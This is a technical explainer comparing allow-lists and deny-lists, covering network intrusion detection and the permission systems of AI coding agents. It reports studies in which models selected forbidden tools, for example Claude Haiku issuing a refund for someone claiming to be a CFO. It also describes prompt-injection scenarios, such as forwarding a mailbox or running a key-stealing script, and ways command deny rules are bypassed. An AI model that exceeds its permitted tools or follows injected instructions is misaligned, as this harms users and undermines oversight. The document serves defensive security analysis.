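According to Anthropic, automated runs now start in `default` mode unless the developer chooses another, while interactive sessions normally start in auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions that no rule has settled. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the less protective `bypassPermissions` mode, where an allow-list has no effect.

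A developer who wants an exclusive allow-list of tools can get one more directly with the command-line option `--tools`, which Anthropic recommends for restricting which tools are available. The `--allowedTools` option instead names tools that run without a prompt. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.248 Major Updates* (2026), a newer option, `--restricted`, removes the tools that run commands or fetch web pages unless the user names them with `--tools`. It also keeps file tools inside the working directory and refuses `bypassPermissions`.

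GitHub makes the same separation in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. One option lists the tools available to the agent, another lists what it may do without asking, and a third lists what it may not do at all. In GitHub's example, the agent has tools for searching, editing and running commands, and may use the version-control program `git` without asking, but may not run `git push`. "Allowed" and "available" sound alike, but an item missing from the allowed list may still run, whereas one missing from the available list doesn't exist for the agent.

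### Unlisted calls in other systems

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has both allow-lists and deny-lists. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also describes a sandbox, which determines what commands can do, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex has to ask for approval. An administrator can restrict Codex to reading files, without listing any commands, by combining a read-only sandbox with a policy of never asking.

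Codex also has command rules, and an `allow` entry has a stronger effect there than in Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it lets a matching command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Commands that match no rule can still run inside the sandbox, so a mistaken `allow` entry removes a boundary that the operating system would otherwise have enforced. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest, so a prohibition overrides an `allow` entry here too.

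Codex's network proxy, by contrast, uses an exclusive allow-list of domains. Commands have no network access by default, and if an administrator turns on both access and the proxy, commands can reach only the outside destinations the administrator has added. However, a single `*` entry turns the list into a deny-list by admitting every public host that no rule denies.

OpenAI (2026) has published part of the configuration it uses for its own engineers. The command rules let Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub and inspect running services outside the sandbox. The network policy permits some domains, blocks the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`, and requires approval for any unfamiliar domain. Unlike an inline packet filter, the policy can therefore hold a request to an unlisted domain while someone investigates.

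GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a feature still in beta, lets administrators choose one of three settings for each tool. "Always Allow" runs the tool silently, "Always Ask" shows the user an approval card, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. The default settings allow tools that read and require approval for tools that write or delete. A project can tighten its group's rules but can't loosen them.

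GitLab also has separate defaults for a missing rule and for a failure of the rule system. A tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow, but if the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error, the agent gets no tools. Suricata similarly has a separate exception policy for traffic it can't parse. Withholding all tools during an outage doesn't protect against a dangerous new tool that nobody has classified, because when the service is working, it returns Always Allow for that tool.

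The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for how agents find and call tools, but Microsoft explains that it has no built-in point for checking whether an agent may make a particular call. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit adds this check between the agent and the servers that provide the tools. Before each call, the toolkit evaluates written rules and allows the call, denies it or requires approval. The same rules always give the same result for the same call.

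The toolkit also checks tool descriptions and tool outputs before they reach the model. It scans the descriptions for hidden instructions, which the author of a malicious tool can put there. As of April 2026, when the toolkit was in public preview, it evaluated calls one at a time and couldn't detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

### A list in the prompt against a list in a proxy

All of these vendors put their rules outside the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how much difference that makes by comparing an exclusive allow-list in the model's prompt with a proxy that enforced a similar restriction.

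Uppala built a registry of 507 tools modeled on real services, such as Stripe for payments and Slack for messaging. Each tool belonged to a domain, such as payments or analytics, and each agent had permission for one domain. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks for which the most relevant tool was outside the agent's domain. A quarter of the tasks requested the forbidden operation directly, a quarter implied it without naming it, a quarter included a claim of special authority, and a quarter began with a harmless request that led up to a forbidden one.

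Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received 71 to 182 tools from both domains, with no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a prompt that named every authorized tool and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy removed the unauthorized tools from the list before the model received it, and also checked each call in case the model named a tool it hadn't been shown. The figures give the share of tasks in which the model selected an unauthorized tool.

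| Model | No guidance | Allow-list in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

With the list in the prompt, the models still selected a forbidden tool in 74, 8 and 23 of the 200 tasks respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 was especially susceptible to claims of authority. In one such task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer asked an analytics agent for an urgent $5,000 refund, and the model selected the refund tool. It selected a forbidden tool in 96% of these tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list. For Qwen, the list made no apparent difference when the request only implied the forbidden operation. Qwen selected a forbidden tool in 52% of those tasks without the list and 58% with it, a gap of three tasks.

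The 0% in the last column follows from the design. The model could choose only from authorized tools, and the proxy would have refused any other name, so any model would have scored 0% as long as the proxy worked correctly. The experiment's evidence is in the middle column, where three models followed the same kind of written list to very different degrees.

Those rates probably overstate how often the models would break the list in ordinary use, because Uppala required them to call a tool in every task, so they couldn't decline. In a second experiment, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their authorized tools couldn't satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of these cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. These requests differed from the adversarial ones, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest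 that requiring a tool call accounts for much of Haiku's failure rate and less of the others'.

The second experiment also tested the agents on 140 ordinary requests that they were authorized to carry out. Compared with the prompt alone, the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, while Haiku's stayed below 20% in both conditions. The proxy refused no authorized call. Uppala attributes the differences to the change in the set of tools each model had to choose from. The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list, whereas putting an allow-list for 500 tools in the prompt would take about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) every time.

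Uppala acknowledges several limits. The study used a single prompt template, and better instructions might have lowered the rates. It covered only three small models, and Anthropic already counts one of them, Haiku 4.5, among its older models. The guarantee assumes that attackers haven't stolen the key that certifies each agent's identity or altered the tool registry, and it doesn't cover an agent that passes work to another agent with wider permissions. Because the proxy authorizes tools by domain, it wouldn't stop a payments agent from refunding the wrong customer.

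Other tests support the main finding but give very different rates. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the prompt told models that high-risk calls required a signed, expiring token, and their context also contained a forged record. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the forbidden call every time and GPT-4.1-mini did so 99.4% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. An outside check rejected every call that lacked a valid token. Microsoft measured a violation rate of 26.67% in an internal test of 60 prompts when agents had only safety instructions. Haiku's rate was 11.5% in one study and zero in another, so neither should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

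Millstone and colleagues tested a boundary that controls both an agent's calls and the data returned to it. Every call is denied by default, and the owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do. A separate policy for each agent can narrow that permission but never widen it. The boundary can also remove records or fields from a response before the model receives it, so an agent can read a work ticket without seeing the password that someone pasted into it.

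Four models were tested in 3,621 trials on imitations of two workplace systems. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action took effect. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% for agents with prompts alone to 0.2% with the boundary. The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, though some of the lost work had depended on data or actions that the policy prohibited. On a combined measure, useful work completed without a violation rose by about 22 percentage points. In four answers, the agent still revealed a protected value that had never reached it, having reconstructed the value from what it was permitted to read.

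## How well do lists stop attacks nobody has seen before?

Even a perfectly enforced list contains only what its author thought of. In tests, deny-list signatures miss most new attacks but catch some, and they also miss many old ones. Many writers go further and conclude that a deny-list lets every new attack through. *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) describes systems such as Suricata and Snort, another open-source IPS, as "blind to zero-day attacks by construction". A zero-day attack exploits a flaw before the software's maker has had any time to fix it. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) also lists an inability to detect unknown attacks among the limits of signatures.

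### What old signatures catch

In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) tested Snort with an old official rule set against 356 severe attacks. The rules were older than 183 of the attacks, but their writers could in theory have known about the other 173. Snort detected a mean of 17% of the new attacks and 54% of the known ones. At those rates it missed about 152 new attacks and 80 known ones, so roughly a third of the attacks it missed were not new.

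Holm then looked at how the new attacks had set off alerts, how prone the signatures behind those alerts were to false alarms, and how easily an attacker could avoid triggering them. Allowing for these problems reduced the estimated detection rate for new attacks to 8.2%.

The new attacks that Snort caught shared features with older ones. Some requested files or commands already known to be sensitive, and some interacted with a login mechanism. Others contained a run of no-operation instructions, which do nothing and which attackers often put before their own code. A signature for any of these features can match an attack on a flaw that the signature's writer had never heard of.

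Real zero-day attacks often have such features. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) examines 42 recent incidents in detail, compares them with two larger databases, and concludes that the attackers exploited new flaws but mostly did familiar things with them. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. An attacker could send a server some text to log, and the text would make the component fetch and run code from a remote machine. Attackers had long tried to run code on other people's servers, but this flaw existed for more than eight years before anyone publicly reported it.

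Part of Jibunoh and colleagues' conclusion is true by definition, because they only count an attack as a zero-day if it exploits an unknown flaw. Their finding about familiar behavior is more informative, and it fits Holm's result.

It also fits the experience of Snort's rule writers. In *Zero day attack protection*, a message to a Snort mailing list, Esler (2013) said that the Sourcefire team "quite often" came across a vulnerability that an existing rule covered. They then added a reference to the old rule. Esler gave no count, so the message is better evidence that such cases occur than of how often they do.

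*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reproduces a signature that isn't tied to any particular malware, so it can match malware nobody has seen before. It raises an alert when a machine downloads a program with a very short name, such as `ab1.exe`, and the request doesn't identify the web page that led to it. Legitimate software also downloads files this way, so the signature's writers had to add a list of exceptions for antivirus companies and other sites to make it usable.

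### Why known attacks get through

Most signatures are narrower than that. Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004), in *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, measured how much an attacker has to change a known attack to avoid its signature. They built a program that generated variants of ten published exploits, for example by encoding a web address differently or splitting the attack across more packets. They launched the variants at vulnerable servers and excluded any that didn't work.

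Snort and RealSecure, a leading commercial system at the time, both detected all ten original exploits. The program found working variants that evaded Snort for six of the exploits and RealSecure for nine. Some variants needed only trivial changes. For example, one Snort signature looked for an oversized parameter in a command to a mail server, but read only the first five characters of the stated length, so an attacker could evade it by writing 1024 as `000000001024`. Other variants got through because the sensor and the server interpreted the same request differently.

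The program stopped as soon as one variant of an exploit got through, so these results don't show what share of variants the systems would have missed. Both products have also changed a lot since 2004. Vigna and colleagues' explanation is less dated. Vendors have to publish a signature quickly when an attack becomes public, and a hurried developer may describe one well-known exploit instead of the flaw behind it.

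Signatures can also be narrow by design. According to Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* (2024), developers generally fit them tightly to known exploits so that they rarely match legitimate traffic. A looser signature would catch more variants but also block more harmless requests. Vendors also ship some rules disabled. Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2026-07-21* (2026) added a rule for an attack on the monitoring software Centreon but left it off by default, so it would not have protected administrators who kept the default settings.

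Many other rules don't work on encrypted traffic. In *RuleAutoPilot*, Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) counted 13,645 rules published over two years in Emerging Threats Open, a free ruleset. Of these, 64% need to read unencrypted traffic.

A very large list can also have surprising gaps. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) replayed traffic recorded in 2011 from a botnet, a group of infected computers under an attacker's control. Suricata examined it with 50,010 current Emerging Threats rules and raised no alerts. The paper treats this as evidence that signatures require prior knowledge of a threat, but the botnet was about 15 years old, so the test provides little evidence about new attacks. A rule for the botnet may have been written and later retired, or may never have existed. The paper didn't repeat the test with rules from 2011, so its results don't show which happened.

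The time it takes to write a rule also matters, because a default-allow system lets the attack through until it has the rule. On December 3, 2025, researchers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw that let attackers run code on some web servers without logging in. Nobody had reported exploitation then, but within five days intruders were active on vulnerable machines, according to Ur Rehman and colleagues. During those days, defenders shared a recording of the attack traffic and signatures based on it.

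Their system, RuleAutoPilot, uses AI agents to write Suricata rules from a recording of malware traffic, test them on both malicious and harmless traffic, and repair the ones that fail. A score from 0 to 1 measures how closely the rules' alerts match those of expert-written rules, penalizing both missed and extra matches. With Claude Opus 5, the system scored 0.656 on 200 recordings. It could shorten the period when an attack has no signature, but somebody has to encounter and record the attack first.

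### What machine-learned detectors add

Another approach is to train a program on many attacks so that it learns what they have in common. Cisco's *SnortML* documentation describes a neural network that runs alongside Snort's signatures and estimates the probability that a web request contains an attack. It is trained on both malicious and harmless requests. The first version looked for SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a request. Cisco later added detection of command injection, in which the attacker puts in operating-system commands.

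Cisco's 2024 paper says that SnortML can detect "zero-day variants", meaning unfamiliar ways of exploiting known flaws. This is narrower than detecting zero-day attacks in general. The paper's tests don't measure how well SnortML detects these variants. One group of tests checked for false positives on addresses from popular websites. Another used simulated attacks for which Snort already had signatures, so it could show that SnortML matched the existing rules but not that it caught attacks they missed.

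SnortML also cuts queries off at 1,024 bytes before classifying them, according to Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026), so something else would have to catch an attack placed after that point.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, shows how much variants differ from new kinds of attack. Zaro trained four detectors, two that combined many decision trees and two neural networks, on statistics about network flows, such as duration and packet sizes. The test data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of harmless traffic and staged attacks.

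In one test, Zaro altered known attacks to make the detectors miss them. In another, Zaro removed a family of attacks, such as password guessing, from the training data and tested the detector on that family. Zaro repeated this for six families and set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless flows.

| Detector | Altered versions of known attacks detected, worst case | Attacks from families absent in training detected, average |
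|---|---|---|
| Random forest (trees) | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (trees) | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 94.6% | 22.8% |

All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of unaltered attacks from families they had trained on. The averages for new families combine very different results. Every detector caught attacks that flood a target from many machines, probably because the training data still contained a similar family. When password guessing was left out of training, the random forest caught 57% of it and the other three caught 4% or less.

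The results also varied between training runs. Random forest caught over 80% of unfamiliar port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. An organization that trained such a detector only once could not tell which kind of run it had.

On a second collection of traffic, the random forest detected 83% of attacks from missing families, XGBoost 71% and the 1D-CNN 29%. The two tree-based detectors did much better than Holm's 17%, but the two studies used different attacks and Holm didn't fix the false-positive rate. Both of Zaro's datasets consist of staged attacks from 2017 and 2018. Zaro's figures are most useful for comparing the two columns, which show that a detector can catch almost every altered version of a known attack and still miss most attacks of a new kind. SnortML examines the content of requests instead of flow statistics, so the percentages don't apply to it, but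 a vendor's evidence about variants shouldn't be taken as evidence about new kinds of attack.

### The logic of an exclusive allow-list

An exclusive allow-list doesn't need to recognize attacks. It checks certain fields of each action, which we can call the action's *route*. For a simple firewall, these are the addresses, protocol, port and direction. If r(x) is the route of action x and L is the set of listed routes, the firewall permits x exactly when r(x) is in L.

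An allow-list that filters by route treats an attack like any other traffic, whether or not anyone has seen the attack before. It blocks an attack on an unlisted port even if the attack exploits a flaw discovered that morning. But if it allows a request that loads a page, it also allows one that takes over the server by the same route.

An attack usually has several steps, and an allow-list stops it if at least one step needs a route that isn't on the list. An attacker can look for another version of the attack, so the protection is complete only if every version needs an unlisted route.

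A Log4Shell attack, for example, begins with an ordinary web request, which a public web server has to accept. The server then connects to the attacker's machine to fetch code. If the organization lets its web servers connect only to listed destinations, the firewall blocks this connection even if it has no rule for Log4Shell. But many organizations allow nearly all outgoing traffic by default, which would let the attack succeed. The attack would also succeed if the attacker could place the code at a permitted destination.

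A strict allow-list blocks any attack that needs a route not on the list, but it does not guarantee protection against new attacks that use permitted routes. Signatures and learned detectors have to find those attacks.

### Anomaly detection as a learned allow-list

Anomaly detection is meant to catch the remaining attacks by learning what normal use of each route looks like. Nobody has to write the resulting list, but it records what usually happens on the network rather than what the organization has authorized.

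An attack already under way during training can therefore become part of the profile. Suppose malware on an office computer sends files to an outside server every night during that period. The detector learns that these transfers are normal and ignores them afterward. To remove them from the training data, someone would have to recognize the attack, which is what the detector was supposed to do.

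Networks also change, so a fixed profile gradually becomes inaccurate. Zaro found a small effect even in data covering only five days. Three of the detectors had thresholds set on earlier traffic to flag 1% of harmless flows, but they flagged between 1.4% and 1.6% of later harmless flows.

A detector that updates its profile to keep up also lets an attacker change that profile gradually. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson warned that an attacker could teach such a system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. For example, a detector might raise an alarm when a day's outgoing traffic is more than 10% above the previous day's total. An attacker who increases the total by 5% a day would never trigger the alarm, but would more than double the traffic in 15 days.

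Rare legitimate events cause the opposite problem. A company may copy all its records to another site once a quarter. If the training period lasts days or weeks, as Scarfone and Mell describe, it may not include one of these transfers, and the detector will probably flag the next one. An administrator who wrote the list by hand could have allowed the transfers from the start.

Networks produce many odd but harmless events like this, which make real attacks hard to pick out. Zaro also tested two detectors trained only on harmless traffic. One caught an average of 10.5% of attacks and the other 4.6%. With false positives limited to 1%, an attack has to look stranger than 99% of harmless flows to be caught, and few attacks did.

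The same two detectors looked much better on AUROC, a common measure of how reliably a detector ranks attacks above harmless items. They scored 0.88 and 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would produce far too many alarms. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) reports a new training method that raises AUROC for unfamiliar attacks by about 0.06 over previous models. An administrator can't work out from this improvement in ranking how many more attacks the detector would catch at a tolerable number of false alarms.

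Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a general explanation for these difficulties in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than things unlike any of them. They also pointed out that network traffic is extremely varied, good test data is scarce and mistakes can do serious harm. Even a correct alarm may be of little use, because it shows that something is unusual but not whether it is an attack. Jibunoh and colleagues add that many real zero-day attacks produce statistically normal traffic.

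Some of these objections have weakened. Zaro's random forest caught most attacks from families missing from its training data. It learned from examples of other attacks, a kind of task that Sommer and Paxson considered suitable for machine learning. The two detectors that learned only from harmless traffic did far worse.

### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

Even a very accurate detector has trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, ten of them hostile. A detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

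- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%. In general, if I means that an event is hostile and A means that the detector raises an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

The harmless events outnumber the hostile ones by about 100,000 to one, so the false-positive rate affects the result far more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days. Lowering the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would remove about 990 false alarms a day, and even then only half the alarms would be real.

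Axelsson made this argument with slightly different numbers, using a small organization that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, about two-thirds of alarms are real. That share falls to 58% if the detector catches only 70% of hostile records, and to about 2% if detection is perfect but the false-positive rate rises to 0.1%.

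Axelsson thought staff would soon stop taking such alarms seriously. No one had studied this for intrusion detection at the time, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. The number of alarms is a practical problem for signatures too. In the data collected for *Ruling the Unruly*, rules produced an average of about 46,000 alerts a day, though the number varied widely. If 1% needed attention, staff would have about 460 to deal with each day.

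The detection rates in Zaro's table look less impressive when false alarms are considered. A detector that flags 1% of harmless flows would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million flows, ten times as many as in the example above. Reducing false alarms to a number staff could manage would lower the detection rates further.

In an inline system, a false positive also blocks legitimate activity. Cisco notes that an administrator can set SnortML to raise alerts without blocking, so that its mistakes don't interrupt traffic. But in that mode, SnortML doesn't stop attacks by itself.

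An exclusive allow-list also blocks legitimate traffic, but its mistakes are easier to correct than a statistical detector's. It always makes the same decision about the same route, so once an administrator adds a missing supplier, all of that supplier's later connections get through. A statistical detector can keep making scattered errors on routes that the organization has used for years.

### New tools and new instructions

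For an agent, the route is the part of the tool call that the harness checks, usually the tool's name and sometimes its arguments. An exclusive allow-list gives the same guarantee for tools as for network routes. If an agent may only search a mailbox and send messages, an injected instruction to delete the user's account fails even if its wording is new. Uppala's proxy stopped forbidden tool calls this way, without analyzing the text of any of the 200 adversarial requests.

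This protection depends on a default-deny policy for tools, which neither GitLab's default settings nor an interactive Claude Code session in `default` mode provides.

An injected instruction can also use tools that are already on the list. If an email tells the agent to forward the mailbox to a stranger, the agent needs only its search and send tools. The list permits both, even if the instruction is new, because legitimate tasks use them too. In some cases, every step of the attack is an action the user would normally want. A firewall has the same weakness when a new exploit arrives in a permitted web request.

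The weakness is probably more serious for agents. A network attacker usually needs a flaw in the server's software to do something unexpected through a permitted web connection. Such flaws take effort to find, and the software's maker can fix them. An attacker who injects instructions into an agent's input may need only a new sentence. A deny-list of known malicious sentences would have the same problem as the signature for `freepics.exe`, since rewording a sentence is about as easy as renaming a file.

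Some tools can also perform almost any action, so a new attack can use a tool the list already allows. If a coding agent may run any Python script, that entry covers `report.py`, the script that steals the developer's login key, and every new program the agent writes. Learning what the agent normally does wouldn't easily solve this, because new scripts are normal for a coding agent. A classifier that reviews the agent's actions also faces the base-rate problem Axelsson described. If nearly all the actions are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false.

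Developers can block some new misuses of a permitted tool by checking more of each call. If the harness permits messages only to the user's colleagues, an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger fails because the recipient isn't listed. An instruction to send a colleague something confidential would still succeed.

A deny-list can help here for the same reason that old signatures caught some of Holm's new attacks. Those signatures matched files and commands that attackers tend to want, whatever flaw they exploit. Likewise, a sandbox rule that denies access to the private login key protects the key from `report.py` and from scripts that nobody has written yet.

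## What happens when the checker misreads what it checks?

A sandbox rule that protects a login key applies to the file that a program actually tries to open. A network monitor instead inspects packets on their way to another machine and must predict how that machine will interpret them. If the prediction is wrong, the monitor judges a different message from the one the machine receives.

### Insertion and evasion

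Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described two ways an attacker can make a network monitor misread a message. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the destination rejects, so the monitor's version of the message contains extra data. In an evasion attack, the monitor rejects a packet that the destination accepts, so the monitor's version is missing data.

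Suppose a signature matches the word "ATTACK" and each packet carries one letter.

| Attack | Monitor's version | Destination's version |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: only the monitor accepts an X | ATXTACK | ATTACK |
| Evasion: only the destination accepts the second A | ATTCK | ATTACK |

In both cases, the destination receives the whole word, but the monitor's version doesn't match the signature. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion, but every packet it wrongly rejects creates a chance for evasion. To avoid both, the monitor has to accept exactly what the destination accepts.

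Handley, Paxson and Kreibich's *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), which is unrelated to the 2025 survey of the same name, explains why a monitor can misread traffic. Sometimes its software is incomplete. For example, it may not reassemble fragments, the pieces a network creates when it splits a large packet. Better software can fix that, but it can't supply missing facts about the destination. If two packets contain different data for the same place in a stream, some computers keep the first version and others the second, and the monitor may not know which the destination will keep. It also may not know whether a packet will arrive, because each packet has a limit on how many routers may forward it, and that limit can run out between the monitor and the destination.

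Ptacek and Newsham ran more than two dozen scripted tests on four popular products. Most of the scripts sent a string from a well-known web attack to a target machine in an unusual arrangement of packets. A skilled attacker could have completely evaded all four products. None of them detected the string in fragmented packets, although one could reassemble fragments in other circumstances. Ptacek and Newsham had only limited access to another of the four and couldn't run every test on it.

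Many of the faults were simple bugs in 1990s software, so the results don't show how often current products fail. The more lasting finding is that several problems had no obvious solution unless the monitor had a second source of information about what the destination had accepted. A similar misreading let through some of the attack variants that Vigna and colleagues later tested.

### Why an allow-list has the same problem

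For a stream of packets s, let m(s) be the message that the monitor reconstructs and d(s) the message that the destination reconstructs. A deny-list D lets the stream through when m(s) is not in D, and an exclusive allow-list A lets it through when m(s) is in A. The administrator cares about d(s), but neither list guarantees anything about d(s) when it differs from m(s).

Suppose an exclusive allow-list permits only the word "TACK". An inline sensor ignores the first two packets of "ATTACK" but still forwards them. It reads "TACK" and permits the message, but the destination receives "ATTACK". Suricata's firewall mode also depends on a correct reading, because it applies its rules after reassembly and parsing.

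An exclusive allow-list is still harder to evade. An attacker can get past a signature with any misreading that doesn't match it, and almost any stray letter will do, but can get past an allow-list only if the checker misreads the attack as something on the list. This is hard if the list contains a few exact messages, but much easier if it contains broad patterns, such as any User-Agent that includes "curl".

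An exemption list can fail when the system misreads the source address of traffic. Ptacek and Newsham warned that attackers could forge attacks that seemed to come from an important machine, such as a DNS server, and so make a system with automatic blocking cut that machine off. Operators could prevent this by exempting important machines from blocking, but then an attacker who can forge an exempt address avoids being blocked.

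### Removing the ambiguity

A monitor that can't tell which reading is correct can sometimes follow all of them. Handley and colleagues give the example of a login session in which either backspace or delete erases a letter, but the monitor can't tell which. It keeps two versions of the session, one of which will be right. This stops working when every packet adds another choice. If each letter of "ATTACK" arrived in two versions, there would be 2⁶ = 64 possible readings, and an attacker could keep doubling the number until the monitor ran out of memory.

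Handley and colleagues instead proposed a traffic normalizer, an inline device that rewrites packets so that they can be read only one way. For example, when two packets contain different data for the same place in a stream, the normalizer can replace the later data with the earlier. Both packets then contain the same data for that place, so it doesn't matter which one the destination uses. They identified more than 70 such corrections.

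The normalizer can also get information from the destination. After a restart, it may receive packets from outside for a connection it has no record of. It removes the data from such a packet and forwards the rest, and the internal machine's reply shows whether the connection exists. The sender later retransmits the removed data, as TCP requires.

Some corrections interfere with legitimate traffic. Raising a packet's forwarding limit makes it more likely to arrive, but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on low limits, and can leave packets circulating indefinitely if the route contains a loop. A connection option lets two machines have more data in transit at once. They agree on its value only when they connect, so a normalizer that restarts without saved records can't recover it. Removing the option from every new connection avoids this problem but slows fast long-distance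 links.

A normalizer can't remove every ambiguity. TCP lets a sender mark a byte as urgent, and a setting in the receiving program determines whether that byte stays in the text. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot" as urgent, the program may read "robot" or "root". Handley and colleagues didn't expect this to matter much in practice, because the protocols they knew of kept one setting for a whole connection, so a monitor could follow both possible readings.

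A full proxy goes further than a normalizer. It accepts the client's connection and opens a separate one to the server, so the server receives only packets the proxy has written. Ambiguities in the client's packets therefore don't reach the server. However, the proxy and the server can still interpret the web request itself differently.

NIST describes several other limits of proxies. Each protocol needs its own proxy, and the generic ones that vendors supply for unfamiliar protocols let traffic tunnel through. Data that the proxy can't decrypt goes straight to the application. A proxy in front of a server has to reproduce the server's features, which NIST considers nearly impossible when the server has many. By 2009, organizations used far fewer proxies for incoming traffic than they once had.

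### Failing open and failing closed

An inline device can also drop whatever it can't parse. This is an example of failing closed, which means traffic stops when the protection stops working. A device fails open if traffic continues without protection. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a passive monitor always fails open, because traffic doesn't pass through it. An attacker who crashes the monitor can attack the rest of the network as if the monitor weren't there.

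According to Suricata's *Exception Policies*, Suricata mostly fails closed in IPS mode. By default, it drops the flow when it hits a parser error or runs out of the memory set aside for reassembly. Where it can't drop a whole flow, it drops the packet. In detection mode, its automatic setting ignores these failures.

If a device fails closed, an attacker can interrupt service by opening many connections, filling the device's memory until it starts to drop legitimate traffic. Handley and colleagues suggest that a normalizer short of memory should first discard connections that aren't making progress, because an attacker without help from inside the network will find it hard to fake many active ones.

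Unusual traffic is often harmless. NIST advises against blocking all packet fragments because virtual private networks, which wrap packets inside other packets, often produce them.

Dropping unparseable traffic also works only when the parser detects a problem. In the insertion example, the monitor parsed "ATXTACK" as a complete, well-formed message, so no setting for parser failures would have applied.

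### Command text and what the shell does with it

The same gap exists between an agent's harness, which checks commands as the monitor checks traffic, and the shell, the program that interprets those commands as the destination does traffic. A Claude Code rule for shell commands matches the text the model wrote, but the shell determines what that text does. It replaces variables with stored values, expands wildcards into filenames and runs commands nested inside other commands.

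Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For example, a rule against `git push` misses a push written in another form. A rule can also miss a command that nobody has disguised. A command that searches a whole folder can read a protected file without naming it, so its text contains nothing for a rule about that file to match.

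UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides, describes deny patterns for commands as "guardrails against accidents". The instructor's own settings allow every shell command except those matching about 20 destructive patterns. The instructor accepts the risk because their important work is already saved elsewhere and they review the agent's changes. The slides tell students not to start with these settings, since the deny-list can't block destructive commands that its patterns don't match.

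That is a sensible use of a deny-list when the model isn't trying to evade it. In an evasion attack, the attacker arranges packets so that the monitor misreads them. By contrast, a model mostly writes commands in their usual form, and an unusual one may be accidental. The protection is much weaker after a prompt injection, because the attacker can use the injected text to request a form the rule doesn't match.

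### How coding agents narrow the gap

Claude Code splits a compound command, which joins several commands in one line, and checks each part. It also resolves some other uncertainties in favor of caution, according to Anthropic:

| What the harness finds | When an allow rule can approve it | When a deny rule blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Several commands joined together | Every part is allowed | Any part matches, even a nested one |
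| A variable set in front of a command | The variable is on a built-in safe list | Whatever the variable is |
| A path that links to another location | Both the path and its target match | Either one matches |

This resembles a monitor that follows two interpretations of a session at once, but Claude Code doesn't have to determine which interpretation is right, because it approves only if every one is acceptable.

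Claude Code asks the user before running a command it can't fully parse, and it always asks about commands of more than 10,000 characters. A command can usually wait for a person to review it, unlike a packet in an IPS. In `bypassPermissions` mode, however, Claude Code skips the prompt.

Other coding agents also parse only part of the shell's language. Codex compares its rules with a list of arguments, similar to the one the operating system receives when a program starts, which avoids some uncertainty about where each argument ends. According to OpenAI, when a script is a simple chain of plain words and standard operators, without variables or wildcards, Codex splits it into separate commands. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a parser that helps decide whether Copilot may run a command, but states that it doesn't define a full parser for the standard shell language.

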